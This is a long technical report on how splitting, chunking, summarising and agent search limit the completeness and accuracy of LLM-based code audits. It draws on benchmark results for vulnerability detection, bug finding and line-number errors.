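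Splitting the code limits what a model can find, however good it is. Suppose a codebase has 50 violations of the constructor rule. For 25 of them, all the evidence is in one file. Another 15 need two files, because the method's declaration is in a parent class, and the last 10 need three. If the files are split randomly into six parts, a model that makes no mistakes can establish the 25 single-file violations and, on average, about 3 of the others, for a recall of about 56%.

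The model may not report that a declaration is missing. It may treat the method as overridable, which is the default in Java, and report a false positive whenever the declaration contains `final`. If it treats the method as non-overridable, it misses a violation when the method can in fact be overridden. The prompt should therefore allow a verdict of "undecided" and ask for the name of the missing class, so the user can supply the file and ask again.

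For some questions, splitting mainly causes false positives. Suppose a programmer splits a codebase into six uploads and wants to find every method that nothing calls, so that she can delete it. If a method's callers are all in other uploads, the model will find no calls to it and list it as unused. Combining the six lists keeps all of these errors. She should instead have the model list the calls in each upload, then use a script to find the methods that appear in none of those lists.

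Under Google's current limit of 5,000 files per upload, the 5,785 files would need only two uploads. If one upload held 5,000 files and the other held the remaining 785, two randomly chosen files would be in different uploads about 23% of the time, compared with 50% for two equal halves. But an upload of 5,000 files may be many times larger than the context window, so fewer uploads do not guarantee that the model considers more files together.

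Another approach is to upload every pair of files together at least once. With a limit of 1,000 files, the user can divide the codebase into 12 blocks of up to 500 files and upload every combination of two blocks. That takes 66 uploads instead of six. Doing the same for every group of three files takes 18 smaller blocks and 816 uploads. Nearly all of that work would go into combinations of unrelated files.

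Splitting by folder is an easy improvement because Java projects normally keep each package, a group of related classes, in its own folder, and classes in the same package often use one another. But it loses the links between packages. This matters for the constructor rule because many projects keep their base classes in a shared package, with the subclasses spread across the rest of the codebase. The user can copy the shared package into every upload if it is small enough.

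To split a codebase along its dependencies, a program lists which files inherit from, call or import which others, then divides the files so that as few of these links as possible cross between parts. A random split into six parts ignores these links and breaks about 83% of them. If a dependency split broke only 10%, and breaks were independent, a chain of three files would stay in one part 81% of the time instead of 3%. In the example with 50 violations, the evidence for about 47 would stay together, which would raise the highest possible recall from 56% to 93%.

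The question determines which links to keep. For MET05-J, a class has to stay with its parents but not with its subclasses. For a question about which subclasses override a method, the class has to stay with its subclasses. Some links are also hard for a program to find. Java code can load a class whose name appears only as text in a configuration file, and a dependency list based on imports and calls will omit that link. A widely used class may have links to half the codebase, so the practical solution is to copy it into several parts.

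### Chunks, search results and summaries

Fixed-size chunks don't follow the structure of the code. If each chunk has 100 lines and a method's declaration is 40 lines below the constructor that calls it, a chunk boundary separates them 40% of the time. Overlapping the chunks reduces this problem. With an overlap of 40 lines, any two lines up to 40 lines apart appear together in at least one chunk, but the model has to read about 1.7 times as much text. Overlap within a file doesn't help when a parent class is in a different file. It also produces duplicate findings, which a script has to merge by file and line.

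Similarity search sends the model only a few of the chunks. Chen and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with the query. They supplied ten chunks for each question, five that matched the question and five that matched code quoted in the original discussion. On average, accuracy rose from 6.37 to 6.40 out of 10 and completeness from 5.70 to 5.74.

Returning a fixed number of chunks is a serious limitation when the user needs a complete list. If 50 violations are in 50 different chunks and the search returns ten, recall cannot exceed 20%. The user can ask for more chunks, but may need nearly every chunk in the codebase to be sure of getting all 50 violations. BM25 can still be useful when the property depends on a distinctive word. A search for calls to a method with an unusual name will rank the files containing that name highly, although plain text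 search can find every occurrence with less effort.

Summaries cause a less obvious loss. When a long session fills the window, a product or developer can replace the earlier text with a summary and continue. A summary of `Report.java` might read "prints a report header when created", which is accurate but omits whether `printHeader` is `final`. Without that detail, nobody can tell whether the constructor breaks the rule. If the model reads `SalesReport.java` an hour later, it no longer has the detail that connects the two files. A summary can also easily omit line numbers, and a model relying on it may then give a plausible number instead of the real one.

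A summary works better if the user decides in advance what it must preserve. For MET05-J, each class could have an entry listing its parent, its methods with their modifiers and line numbers, and the methods that each constructor or helper calls. These entries are much shorter than the code and contain nearly everything needed to check the rule. A conventional parser, which reads the structure of source code, can produce them more reliably than a model. The result is a small version of the database that CodeQL builds. The model then only has to combine the entries, which a script could also do.

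### When small tasks help

Agents reduce the amount of code in the context window by searching for the files they need. A developer can also reduce it with an ordinary script that splits the question into many small tasks. For the constructor rule, the script lists every constructor and collects its class, the relevant declarations from parent classes, and any helper methods the constructor calls. The model then judges one constructor at a time.

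This works because the evidence for each decision is small and the script can find it without understanding the code. Suppose there are 2,000 constructors and each bundle takes 3,000 tokens. The model reads 6 million tokens, less than a tenth of the largest codebase, and never more than 3,000 at once. It also no longer has to list the constructors itself. If it gives no verdict for one of them, the script can detect that and query the model again, whereas nobody would notice a constructor missing from a single long answer.

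A bundle should contain the code a careful programmer would need to read before deciding. If that is only the class and its parents, a small task suits the question. Gu and colleagues note that models spot minor, local mistakes more easily than flaws deep in a chain of calls. Small tasks use this strength, but only if the bundle contains the whole chain. For `FilteredSet`, that means including the code of `HashSet` and `AbstractCollection` from Java's standard library.

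Splitting the analysis into small tasks works poorly when the answer depends on comparing many parts of the code. If a programmer wants to find the functions that handle errors unusually, a model given one function at a time has no others to compare it with. One solution is to describe the usual pattern from a sample of the code, then include that description in every task. The quality of the resulting list then depends on whether the sample was representative.

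Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false findings over 2,000 tasks, so a developer who divides the work should save the bundle that produced each finding. Whoever checks the finding can then read the same 3,000 tokens that the model received.

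## Searching with an agent: why locations are missed

An agent working on the constructor question might run a text search for lines that look like constructors, open some of the files, look up the methods those constructors call, and write its list when it judges it has seen enough. This process doesn't guarantee a complete list. Each step relies mostly on the previous step's output, so a location missed early is rarely found later.

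### Where a location drops out

The agent starts by guessing what to search for. Java has no keyword that marks a constructor, so the agent has to describe what one looks like, perhaps with this command:

```
grep -rnE "public [A-Z][A-Za-z]*\(" src/main
```

The pattern matches `public Report() {`, but not `protected Report() {` or `Report() {` with no modifier. It also misses `public Report2() {` because it allows only letters in the name. A good agent will probably try several patterns, but if a search returns 800 of the 1,000 constructors, the results don't show that 200 are missing.

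Next, the agent looks up the methods that each constructor calls. If a constructor calls `init()`, a text search for `init(` returns every declaration and call of a method with that name in the codebase. The agent has to work out which declaration applies from the class inheritance, and it may not have opened the files that define that inheritance. *RepoNav* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of searching with shell commands, because the agent must infer the code's structure from raw output and, even after reaching the right file, choose among its functions. Some links, such as the library call that crashes `FilteredSet`, are not in the project's text.

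Following calls is another place to lose a violation. Consider this class:

```java
public class Invoice {
    public Invoice() {
        setup();
    }
    private void setup() {
        loadDefaults();
    }
    protected void loadDefaults() { }
}
```

An agent that stops after seeing that `setup` is `private` will miss the violation, which is one call further away. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that rely on grep. They stop at the line that calls a function and never reach its private implementation. Codex identified the right files in more than 90% of the study's tasks, but its top five predictions covered all the functions that needed changing in only 83.2%.

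*Coherence Collapse* (2026) measured these losses for three agents repairing bugs, with models that included GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. The percentages give the share of the necessary code that each agent reached:

| Agent | Found by searching | Read | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 78% | 65% | 68% |
| OpenHands | 74% | 71% | 52% |
| LiveSWE | 72% | 58% | 45% |

Most of the loss builds up from left to right, but the measures don't form a strict sequence, because SWE-agent's editing figure is slightly higher than its reading figure. The agents inspected 8 to 12 times as many files as the repairs required, so looking at too little code was at most part of the problem.

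Even an agent that has seen all the relevant code may leave some of it out of its answer. Warrier, Sankaran and White (2026), in *CuraLoc*, examined LocAgent, an agent that takes a bug report and lists the functions that need to change. With GPT-5.2, LocAgent failed to include all of these functions in its first ten answers in 284 runs. In 182 of those runs, its tools had already returned all the necessary code. Similarly, an agent answering a whole-codebase question might open all 50 faulty constructors but report only the six clearest.

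Small losses compound across an agent's steps. If guessing, searching, reading, following calls and reporting each keep 90% of the locations left by the previous step, only 59% reach the final list.

### How many known vulnerabilities agents found

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* shows how much of a known list agents recover when they search real projects. The researchers collected 265 known vulnerabilities from existing datasets, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java, and checked them by hand. They then ran 11 tools on the affected projects:

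- Two general agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, received a prompt that defined the type of vulnerability to look for. The researchers turned off internet search so that the agents could not look up the answers.
- Five specialised pipelines combined a model with a fixed procedure. Besides RepoAudit and LLMDFA, these were KNighter, which writes analyser rules from past repairs; IRIS, in which a model labels functions and CodeQL does the search; and INFERROI, which looks for files and connections that a program opens but never closes.
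- Four static analysers used ready-made rules. Three were CodeQL, Semgrep and SpotBugs, and the fourth was the Clang Static Analyzer, which simulates possible paths through C and C++ code.

A tool received credit for a vulnerability if it reported the faulty point in the code. Several tools handle only some types of vulnerability, so their totals are smaller.

| Tool | Found in C and C++ | Found in Java |
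|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 65 of 110 (59%) | 127 of 155 (82%) |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 66 of 110 (60%) | 99 of 155 (64%) |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | 33 of 105 (31%) |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | – | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2 of 110 (2%) | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 0 of 110 | – |
| CodeQL | 15 of 110 (14%) | 22 of 155 (14%) |
| SpotBugs | – | 23 of 155 (15%) |
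| Semgrep | 0 of 110 | 7 of 105 (7%) |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | – |

The agents did much better than the analysers, whereas in the constructor test both LLM products missed all four violations that a CodeQL query found. The two tests involved different kinds of question. Java's keywords determine whether a method can be overridden, so one handwritten query works for any Java project. Finding a security flaw often depends on knowing what a project's own functions do, and ready-made rules contain little of that knowledge.

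Even the agents' recall depended heavily on the type of flaw. Claude Code found 90% of the path traversal flaws, in which untrusted input determines which file a program opens, but only 36% of the use-after-free flaws, in which a C program keeps using memory it has already released. Codex's recall ranged from 78% for Java resource leaks to 18% for command injection, which had only 11 cases.

Real recall could be lower than these figures. The projects may contain other vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, and those are probably harder to find. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the known ones, although the researchers read the agents' session logs and saw no sign that they relied on such knowledge. Newer models might do better, since both models tested are older than those on sale in December 2026. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small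 differences between tools could be due to chance.

### Names the agent did not search for

Codex missed 44 of the vulnerabilities in C and C++, and Claude Code missed 45. The researchers traced 40 of each agent's misses to two causes. The agent either did not recognise the relevant project functions, such as those that reserve or release memory, or recognised them but did not examine the calls that led to the flaw.

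A memory leak in the Linux kernel illustrates the first cause. A program leaks memory when it reserves some and never releases it. Simplified, the faulty code looks like this:

```c
msg = nlmsg_new(size, flags);
if (!msg)
    return;
if (fill_message(msg) < 0)
    return;               /* msg is never released */
```

Many C functions that reserve memory, such as `malloc` and the kernel's `kmalloc`, have `alloc` in their names, but `nlmsg_new` does not. According to the session logs, both agents inspected the file and ran text searches for functions that might reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new`. Reasoning about the functions they had found could not have exposed this leak. The file has more than 17,000 lines, so reading it all would take about 170,000 tokens at ten tokens a line. The researchers think the agents probably overlooked the name because of the file's size and complexity.

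Across the dataset, in both C/C++ and Java, the vulnerabilities that the agents missed tended to be in larger files than the vulnerabilities they found. File size made little difference to IRIS and INFERROI, which use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a compact form before producing results. Larger files may also contain more complicated code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

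To test directly how much names matter, the researchers took the 50 memory leaks in C and C++ and told four tools which project functions allocate and free memory. They changed nothing else.

| Tool | Found without the names | Found with the names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| CodeQL | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 0 (0%) | 24 (48%) |

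Codex's misses fell from 16 to 5, and Claude Code's from 10 to 2. Each setup was run only once, so chance could explain part of the change, but the improvement was large for all four tools. This is strong evidence that the agents could usually recognise a leak once they knew which functions to look at. However, the test covers only memory leaks, and the researchers supplied a perfect list of names. A team compiling its own list will probably forget some.

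Even with the names, CodeQL missed 22 leaks, often because its built-in rules stop tracking memory once the program stores it in a field of a larger object. The agents also misread the order of execution in a few cases. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, one function reserves memory at line 2770 and returns early at line 2785 without releasing it. Claude Code saw that line 2831 releases the memory and judged the code safe, but the early return skips that line.

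### When the agent stops too soon

In PROBE, Paina and colleagues gave agents the much broader task of reporting every bug in a repository. They used 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The reference set is 2,457 bugs that were already present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

When one agent session audited each repository, the agents missed most bugs mainly because they reported a handful and stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across all 20 projects and recovered 0.6% of the reference set, while GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 and recovered 0.9%. The agents averaged about four findings per project, compared with 123 reference bugs. Even if all 86 of Sonnet 5's findings had matched different reference bugs, its recall would have been only 3.5%.

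Paina and colleagues then divided the projects' files into 740 small sets and started a separate session for each, in which the agent could still open any other file. With a short prompt that only listed the files to audit, recall rose to 5.3% for Sonnet 5 and 5.8% for Luna. When the prompt also included the text of the files, a description of the project and part of its call graph, recall reached 7.9% and 7.6%, respectively. The highest recall in the study was 20.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, which reported 8,285 findings. Models that reported more findings tended to have higher recall (a correlation of 0.94).

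Findings that don't match the reference set can still be correct. The set contains only bugs that the maintainers fixed by July 2026, so it leaves out bugs they had not noticed or had not had time to repair. Paina and colleagues had a panel of four models, all of which they had also tested as bug finders, check a sample of the findings by trying to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 84% of the sampled findings outside the reference set. A person who graded 180 of the sampled findings agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts, again excluding inconclusive ones. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a tool that reported exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47% on this benchmark.

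Mistakes in the reference set cannot explain the low recall either. In a hand-checked sample of 100 reference bugs, 12 appeared to be wrong. If 12% of the whole set is wrong and no agent matched any of those entries, removing them would raise the best recall from 20.8% to only about 24%.

The agents also tended to find different kinds of bug from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' repairs. Missing branches, where the code fails to handle a kind of input it is supposed to support, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the repairs. Agents may report fewer missing branches because noticing one requires knowing what the rest of the project expects the code to handle, whereas a wrong comparison is visible on one line.

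The recall figures don't transfer directly to the constructor question, because a codebase has a fixed number of constructors to check, whereas "find every bug" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a bug and when to stop. They are still a reason for caution with broad prompts such as "list all the security problems in this project", since an agent that reports ten good findings may have left out others.

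### Flaws that span several files

Tracing a flaw through several files is harder than recognising one visible in a single file. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with eight models on 265 code changes, unrelated to the 265 vulnerabilities above. Each change had introduced a vulnerability into a large C, C++ or Rust project, such as the Firefox browser. The agent received the change and the rest of the repository, but no description of the flaw. It received credit only if it explained the cause; naming the right place was not enough.

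Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. Averaged over all eight models, it was 69.6% for flaws that took only one file to explain and 38.5% for flaws that took five or more. Flaws that involve many files often come from larger changes, which could account for some of the difference. But among changes that touched at least six files, recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6%.

One flaw came from a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The change made a function expect a different kind of index, but a caller in a file outside the change still passed the old kind. An agent that read only the changed code would see nothing wrong. It could miss indirect violations of the constructor rule in the same way.

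These agents had a large advantage over agents searching whole repositories because they were reviewing changes, and the change nearly always included a file that held part of the flaw. The agents failed to open any such file in only 1.5% of their misses. In 68% of the misses, an agent reported a problem in the right file but described a different fault. Yang and colleagues therefore mostly measured how well models understand code that someone has already pointed them to. An agent answering a whole-codebase question must find that code first, so its recall on comparable flaws would probably be lower.

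Newer models help. With the same agent software and reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8%. Combining models also helped, but the eight together still missed 23 flaws.

### Handing the search to another agent

An agent that delegates its searching to a sub-agent depends on what the sub-agent includes in its condensed result. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared this design with similarity search over an index, using 720 questions about 15 Python projects. They ran both designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all of which are now old.

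The delegating agents answered 46.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.2% for the agents that used an index. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 50 for Gemini 3 Flash. In 41.8% of the delegating agents' failures, or about one in seven of all their runs, the sub-agent's work did not reach the main agent in a usable form. The main agent still wrote a fluent, confident answer in 91% of those cases. In another 24.4% of failures, the agent searched at length without finding the right code.

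More searching did not reliably help. Runs with more tool calls succeeded less often, probably because harder questions take longer. So a long session log is poor evidence that an agent has found everything.

The results don't show that an index is better for complete lists. The questions were about what happens, or why, where or how it happens. A few relevant chunks of code may be enough to answer them, but a complete list requires every relevant chunk. The researchers also tested only one implementation of delegation, built with the open-source toolkit LangChain, so products such as Claude Code may do better.

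The hand-off is especially risky for lists because a summary can easily drop entries. Suppose a sub-agent finds 14 violations and returns "several constructors call overridable methods, including those of `Report` and `Invoice`". The main agent receives only two class names and no line numbers. The user can reduce this risk by telling the main agent to have every sub-agent write its full results to a file, one row per location, and to build the final answer from those files.

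### Getting a more complete list

PROBE suggests that the easiest improvement is to ask narrower questions. Splitting the audit into small sets of files raised recall roughly tenfold with the same model. For the constructor rule, the user can start a fresh session for each package and name the files it must cover, while letting the agent open parent classes outside the package. If the user splits an upload instead, the model can't open a parent class that is in another part.

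When the property depends on the project's own functions, it helps to give the agent their names. For example, a programmer who wants every database command that includes text typed by a user can tell the agent that her team sends commands through `runReport` and `Store.fetch`. If she doesn't know the names, she can have the agent find them in a separate task and review the result before asking the main question. Functions often come in pairs, so finding one can lead to the other. The kernel releases the memory from `nlmsg_new` with `nlmsg_free`, so a search for `free` can lead to `nlmsg_new`, which a search for `alloc` would miss.

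It is safer still to have a program list the functions and let the model classify them. IRIS does this with every function that a project defines or imports. LLMDFA instead shows the model a few examples and asks it to predict which functions matter. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, 38 of LLMDFA's misses occurred because the predicted functions did not match those in the project. With GPT-4, IRIS found 13 of the 39 vulnerabilities that both pipelines attempted, and LLMDFA found none. With GPT-5.4, IRIS found 6 and LLMDFA found 1. But listing the functions is not enough on its own. Codex found 16 of the same 39 vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 23, both without such a list.

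A program can also supply the links between functions. CuraLoc, built by Warrier and colleagues, first maps a project's classes, functions, calls and overrides. The model chooses starting points and the kind of link to follow from each, such as callers or overriding methods, and a program collects the linked code. On 35 bug reports that required changes in several places, adding this code raised the number of complete answers from 19 to 24. In a test on 454 bug reports with GPT-6 Astra, CuraLoc put every necessary function among its first ten answers in 89.2% of cases, compared with 85.9% for LocAgent.

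Most of CuraLoc's remaining failures began when the model left out necessary code while choosing what to examine. In tests with GPT-5.2, 93.9% of these failures involved a necessary function that had not reached the final stage. When all the necessary functions reached it, the model returned the complete set 98.4% of the time. A parser can list every candidate for the constructor question, but a bug report gives no mechanical way to choose which code to examine.

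The user should run such a program before the agent starts, since agents tend to ignore an optional call-graph tool and use grep. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* proposes another solution, in which a program writes each function's callers and callees into the code as comments, where the agent's text searches will find them. For the `Invoice` class, a comment beside `setup` would name `loadDefaults` and point the agent to the call it might otherwise miss.

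Some questions have no obvious list of candidates. For example, a parser cannot find every place where a program handles personal data, because the data may pass through ordinary text variables with uninformative names. For these questions, the user can still divide the code, give the agent the names of known fields and functions, and repeat the search with any new names the agent finds. The search can stop when a round produces no new names, but it may still miss a function that shares no name or link with those already found.

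## Reading the report: false positives and irrelevant lines

An agent's list can include wrong entries as well as omit correct ones, and some wrong entries take much longer to recognise than others. If a reported line is blank or holds only a closing brace, the reader sees the problem as soon as she opens the file. If the line contains real code that is irrelevant to the question, she has to compare it with what she asked. A plausible line whose supporting argument fails at one step takes the longest to reject, because she has to find that step.

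### Blank lines and closing braces

Nazari and colleagues report that models frequently flag empty or irrelevant lines. A small error in the line number is enough to cause this. Here is `Report.java` again, with its lines numbered:

```
1  public class Report {
2      public Report() {
3          printHeader();
4      }
5      public void printHeader() {
6          System.out.println("Report");
7      }
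8  }
```

The violation is on line 3. A tool that reports line 4, the closing brace, is off by one but has probably found the right call.

Source files don't contain line numbers. An editor adds them by counting line breaks, but a model that receives only the text has to work them out itself. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes two common explanations for miscounting: tokens don't match the items being counted, and attention becomes less precise as the number of items grows. It also finds that a model's internal state can contain the right count even when the model writes a wrong one. Finding an item by its position seems to be harder than counting. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the larger models counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly but struggled to pick out items by position, and most source files are far longer than 20 lines.

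In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), every model named the right file but gave the wrong position within it. The researchers blame tokenisation, though they did not test that explanation.

Printing line numbers beside the code does not fully solve the problem. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) showed models two versions of a program that differed in one line, with the line numbers displayed, and asked for the number of the changed line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact number 55% of the time and came within one line 91% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 were exactly right only about 7% of the time. In an early version of the test, the program text began with a blank line, so a model that started counting at the first visible line was off by one. A tool that trims blank lines before sending a file to a model can cause the same shift.

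It helps to ask for the text of the line as well as its number. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) avoids line numbers by having the model return the program with a marker at the end of each faulty line. A script then matches the marked lines to the original, allowing for small changes in formatting. For a whole codebase, a script can search the named file for the quoted line and correct the number. If the text isn't in the file, the finding deserves much more suspicion than one with only a wrong line number.

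A wrong line number alone is a poor reason to discard a finding. In *RepoDebug* (2025), models sometimes repaired the right code even when they had misidentified the line.

### Real lines that don't answer the question

The constructor question has several conditions, and a model may report code that meets only some of them. For example, it may report a constructor that contains `log.start();`, which calls an overridable method on a different object, or an ordinary method that calls `printHeader()` after the object is complete. Both lines call overridable methods, but neither breaks the rule.

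Sometimes the model misjudges what a function does, and the mistake affects every place where the function is used. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, IRIS labelled Java's `Map.put()` as a sensitive operation that untrusted data should not reach. The method only stores a value in a lookup table, and Java programs use it constantly, so this one label produced many false warnings.

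A model may also offer general advice instead of answering. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), which describes a code review system, gives an example in which the model correctly reported that three functions fetched an object in the same way and suggested moving the code into a shared function. The code was only three lines long, and the suggestion was trivial. A model is more likely to answer this way when asked to "find problems" than when asked a question with exact conditions.

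### Plausible lines whose argument fails

The same system produced a more convincing mistake about this line of C++:

```cpp
buffers = new(buffer.data()) EndToEndBuffers
```

The model warned of a possible memory leak because `new` normally reserves memory that the program must later release. But the code used placement new, which builds an object in memory the program already has. A reader who doesn't know the difference would probably accept the warning.

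*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured how often warnings are wrong in ordinary use by running its tools on 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects, including pieces of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the Java server Jenkins. It estimated each tool's false discovery rate from up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in total.

| Tool | Warnings, C and C++ | False discovery rate | Warnings, Java | False discovery rate |
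|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 345 | 86% | – | – |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 1,008 | 86% |
| Semgrep | 40 | 100% | 329 | 93% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 268 | 79% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 453 | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 270 | 96% | – | – |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 1,068 | 96% |
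| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 10 | 100% |

Codex did far better than the rest, but its false positive rates are based on only 22 warnings in C and C++, of which 2 were wrong, and 22 in Java, of which 7 were wrong. If those warnings are typical of what it would report elsewhere, the 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 28% for C and C++ and about 16% to 53% for Java.

A single project can also account for most of a tool's correct warnings. Claude Code had 14 correct warnings in C and C++, 11 of them in gpac, a multimedia toolkit. On the other projects, 36 of its 39 warnings were wrong.

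The same toolkit, gpac, accounted for 6,345 of CodeQL's 6,774 warnings in C and C++. Of these, 4,827 flagged a missing check for a null pointer (one that points to nothing), but the functions involved never return one under the project's conventions. The researchers judged at most 300 warnings per project, so the 86% figure gives gpac less weight than its share of the warnings. Weighting each project by its full number of warnings gives about 77%. A reader who knows the convention can dismiss thousands of these warnings at once, whereas each wrong warning from an agent usually needs its own explanation.

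CodeQL's rates apply to ready-made security rules, not to a query written for a precise question such as the one about constructors.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

The researchers read 355 warnings themselves and drew up a list of causes. Codex then assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false positives.

| Cause | All tools | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code misclassified as relevant | 63% | 42% | 16% |
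| Context cut off between functions | 15% | 19% | 36% |
| Guard, check or clean-up overlooked | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Path that the program's structure rules out | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| Path that the program's values rule out | 4% | 3% | 20% |
| Other | 2% | 3% | 3% |

An older version of IRIS, running GPT-4, produced almost a third of all the false positives, and nearly nine in ten of those were misclassifications. Without it, the share of misclassifications across all tools falls from 63% to 52%. Codex, which assigned the causes, also checked first whether the tool had picked relevant code and looked for other mistakes only if it had, so a warning with two mistakes often counts as a misclassification. People who checked 425 of these assignments agreed with 88% of them, and most of the disagreements involved warnings with more than one mistake.

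A model can misclassify code because of a name. In one case, a model treated a variable called `new` as a pointer to newly allocated memory and warned that it might be null. The rest of its reasoning followed from that mistake.

Cut-off context is harder to notice because the reported function can look faulty when read alone. Claude Code reported a memory leak in a part of the Linux kernel that, simplified, looks like this:

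```c
int create_cache(struct zs_pool *pool)
{
    pool->handle_cachep = reserve_memory();
    if (next_step_fails())
        return -1;             /* reported as a leak */
    return 0;
}

struct zs_pool *zs_create_pool(void)
{
    ...
    if (create_cache(pool))
        goto err;
    ...
err:
    zs_destroy_pool(pool);     /* releases the memory */
    return NULL;
}
```

`create_cache` does return without releasing the memory it has just reserved. But it stores the memory's address in `pool`, which belongs to the caller, so the memory is still reachable. When `create_cache` fails, `zs_create_pool` jumps to its error handling and calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which releases the memory by calling `destroy_cache`. Claude Code read `create_cache` correctly but didn't account for what its caller does. It made the opposite mistake with the ImageMagick leak, which it missed because it relied on a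 later release that the program never reached.

The Vim warning describes a path that cannot exist. Vim has two functions called `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one in `gui_haiku.cc` for the Haiku operating system and one in `gui_w32.c` for Windows. Any build of Vim includes only one of them. The file `window.c` calls the function twice in a row, and a model matched the first call to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version. Both functions and both calls exist, so a reader who checks only the quoted lines would not notice that the path combines code from two different builds.

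### Codex judging its own warnings

Codex also decided which of the 6,442 warnings were wrong, including its own. If it misreads a function while searching, it may misread the function again while judging, which would make its false discovery rate look too low.

The researchers checked 621 of these verdicts by hand. For each tool and project, they took up to five warnings that Codex had classified as real and up to five that it had classified as false. This sample included all 44 of Codex's own warnings, because there were never more than five of either kind on one project. The researchers agreed with 94% of the verdicts they checked and, after adjusting for how common each kind of warning was, estimated an accuracy of 98% for the whole set.

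The check makes Codex's low rates much more credible, but the 94% covers all the tools, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 35 disputed verdicts concerned Codex's own warnings. The reviewers may also have accepted some of Codex's mistakes if they saw its reasoning before forming a view. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the two agents. For Codex's rate in C and C++ to match Claude Code's, about 14 of the 20 Codex warnings judged correct would have to be wrong.

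### Why repaired code still looks vulnerable

*Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, a study led from Boston University by Ullah, Han and colleagues (preprint late 2023, conference 2024), tested eight models, all now very old, on vulnerable code and repaired versions of it. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4 two difficult programs, one allowing SQL injection and the other writing past the end of a block of memory. GPT-4 flagged both programs in all ten runs at every setting for randomness, but it also flagged the repaired versions in all ten runs.

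Ullah and colleagues found that familiar function names influenced the models' answers. The C function `strcat` joins two pieces of text and has often caused memory errors. Models called code vulnerable because it contained `strcat`, even when the code used the function safely. Replacing it with `strncat`, which has a safer reputation, could make them accept unsafe code.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still have this problem. In *TREAT* (2025), even the best models did markedly worse when they had to distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), which included Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions of the same code.

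The most detailed test is by Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model saw one function at a time and judged it three times, and the majority verdict counted. Here are the results for four of the 68 models:

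| Model | Flagged only the vulnerable version | Flagged both | Flagged neither | Flagged only the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |

Only the first column counts as correct. GPT-5.2 flagged about 84% of the repaired functions, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 55%.

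The last column shows how much of the first could be luck. Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*. It will flag only the vulnerable version in *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, and only the repaired version in the same share. Both shares are 25% when *p* is one half. Subtracting the last column from the first gives a better measure of whether the model responds to the repair. The difference is 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, it is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

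An F1 score can hide this failure. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the four models, at 67%, but a model that flagged every function in this test would also score 67%.

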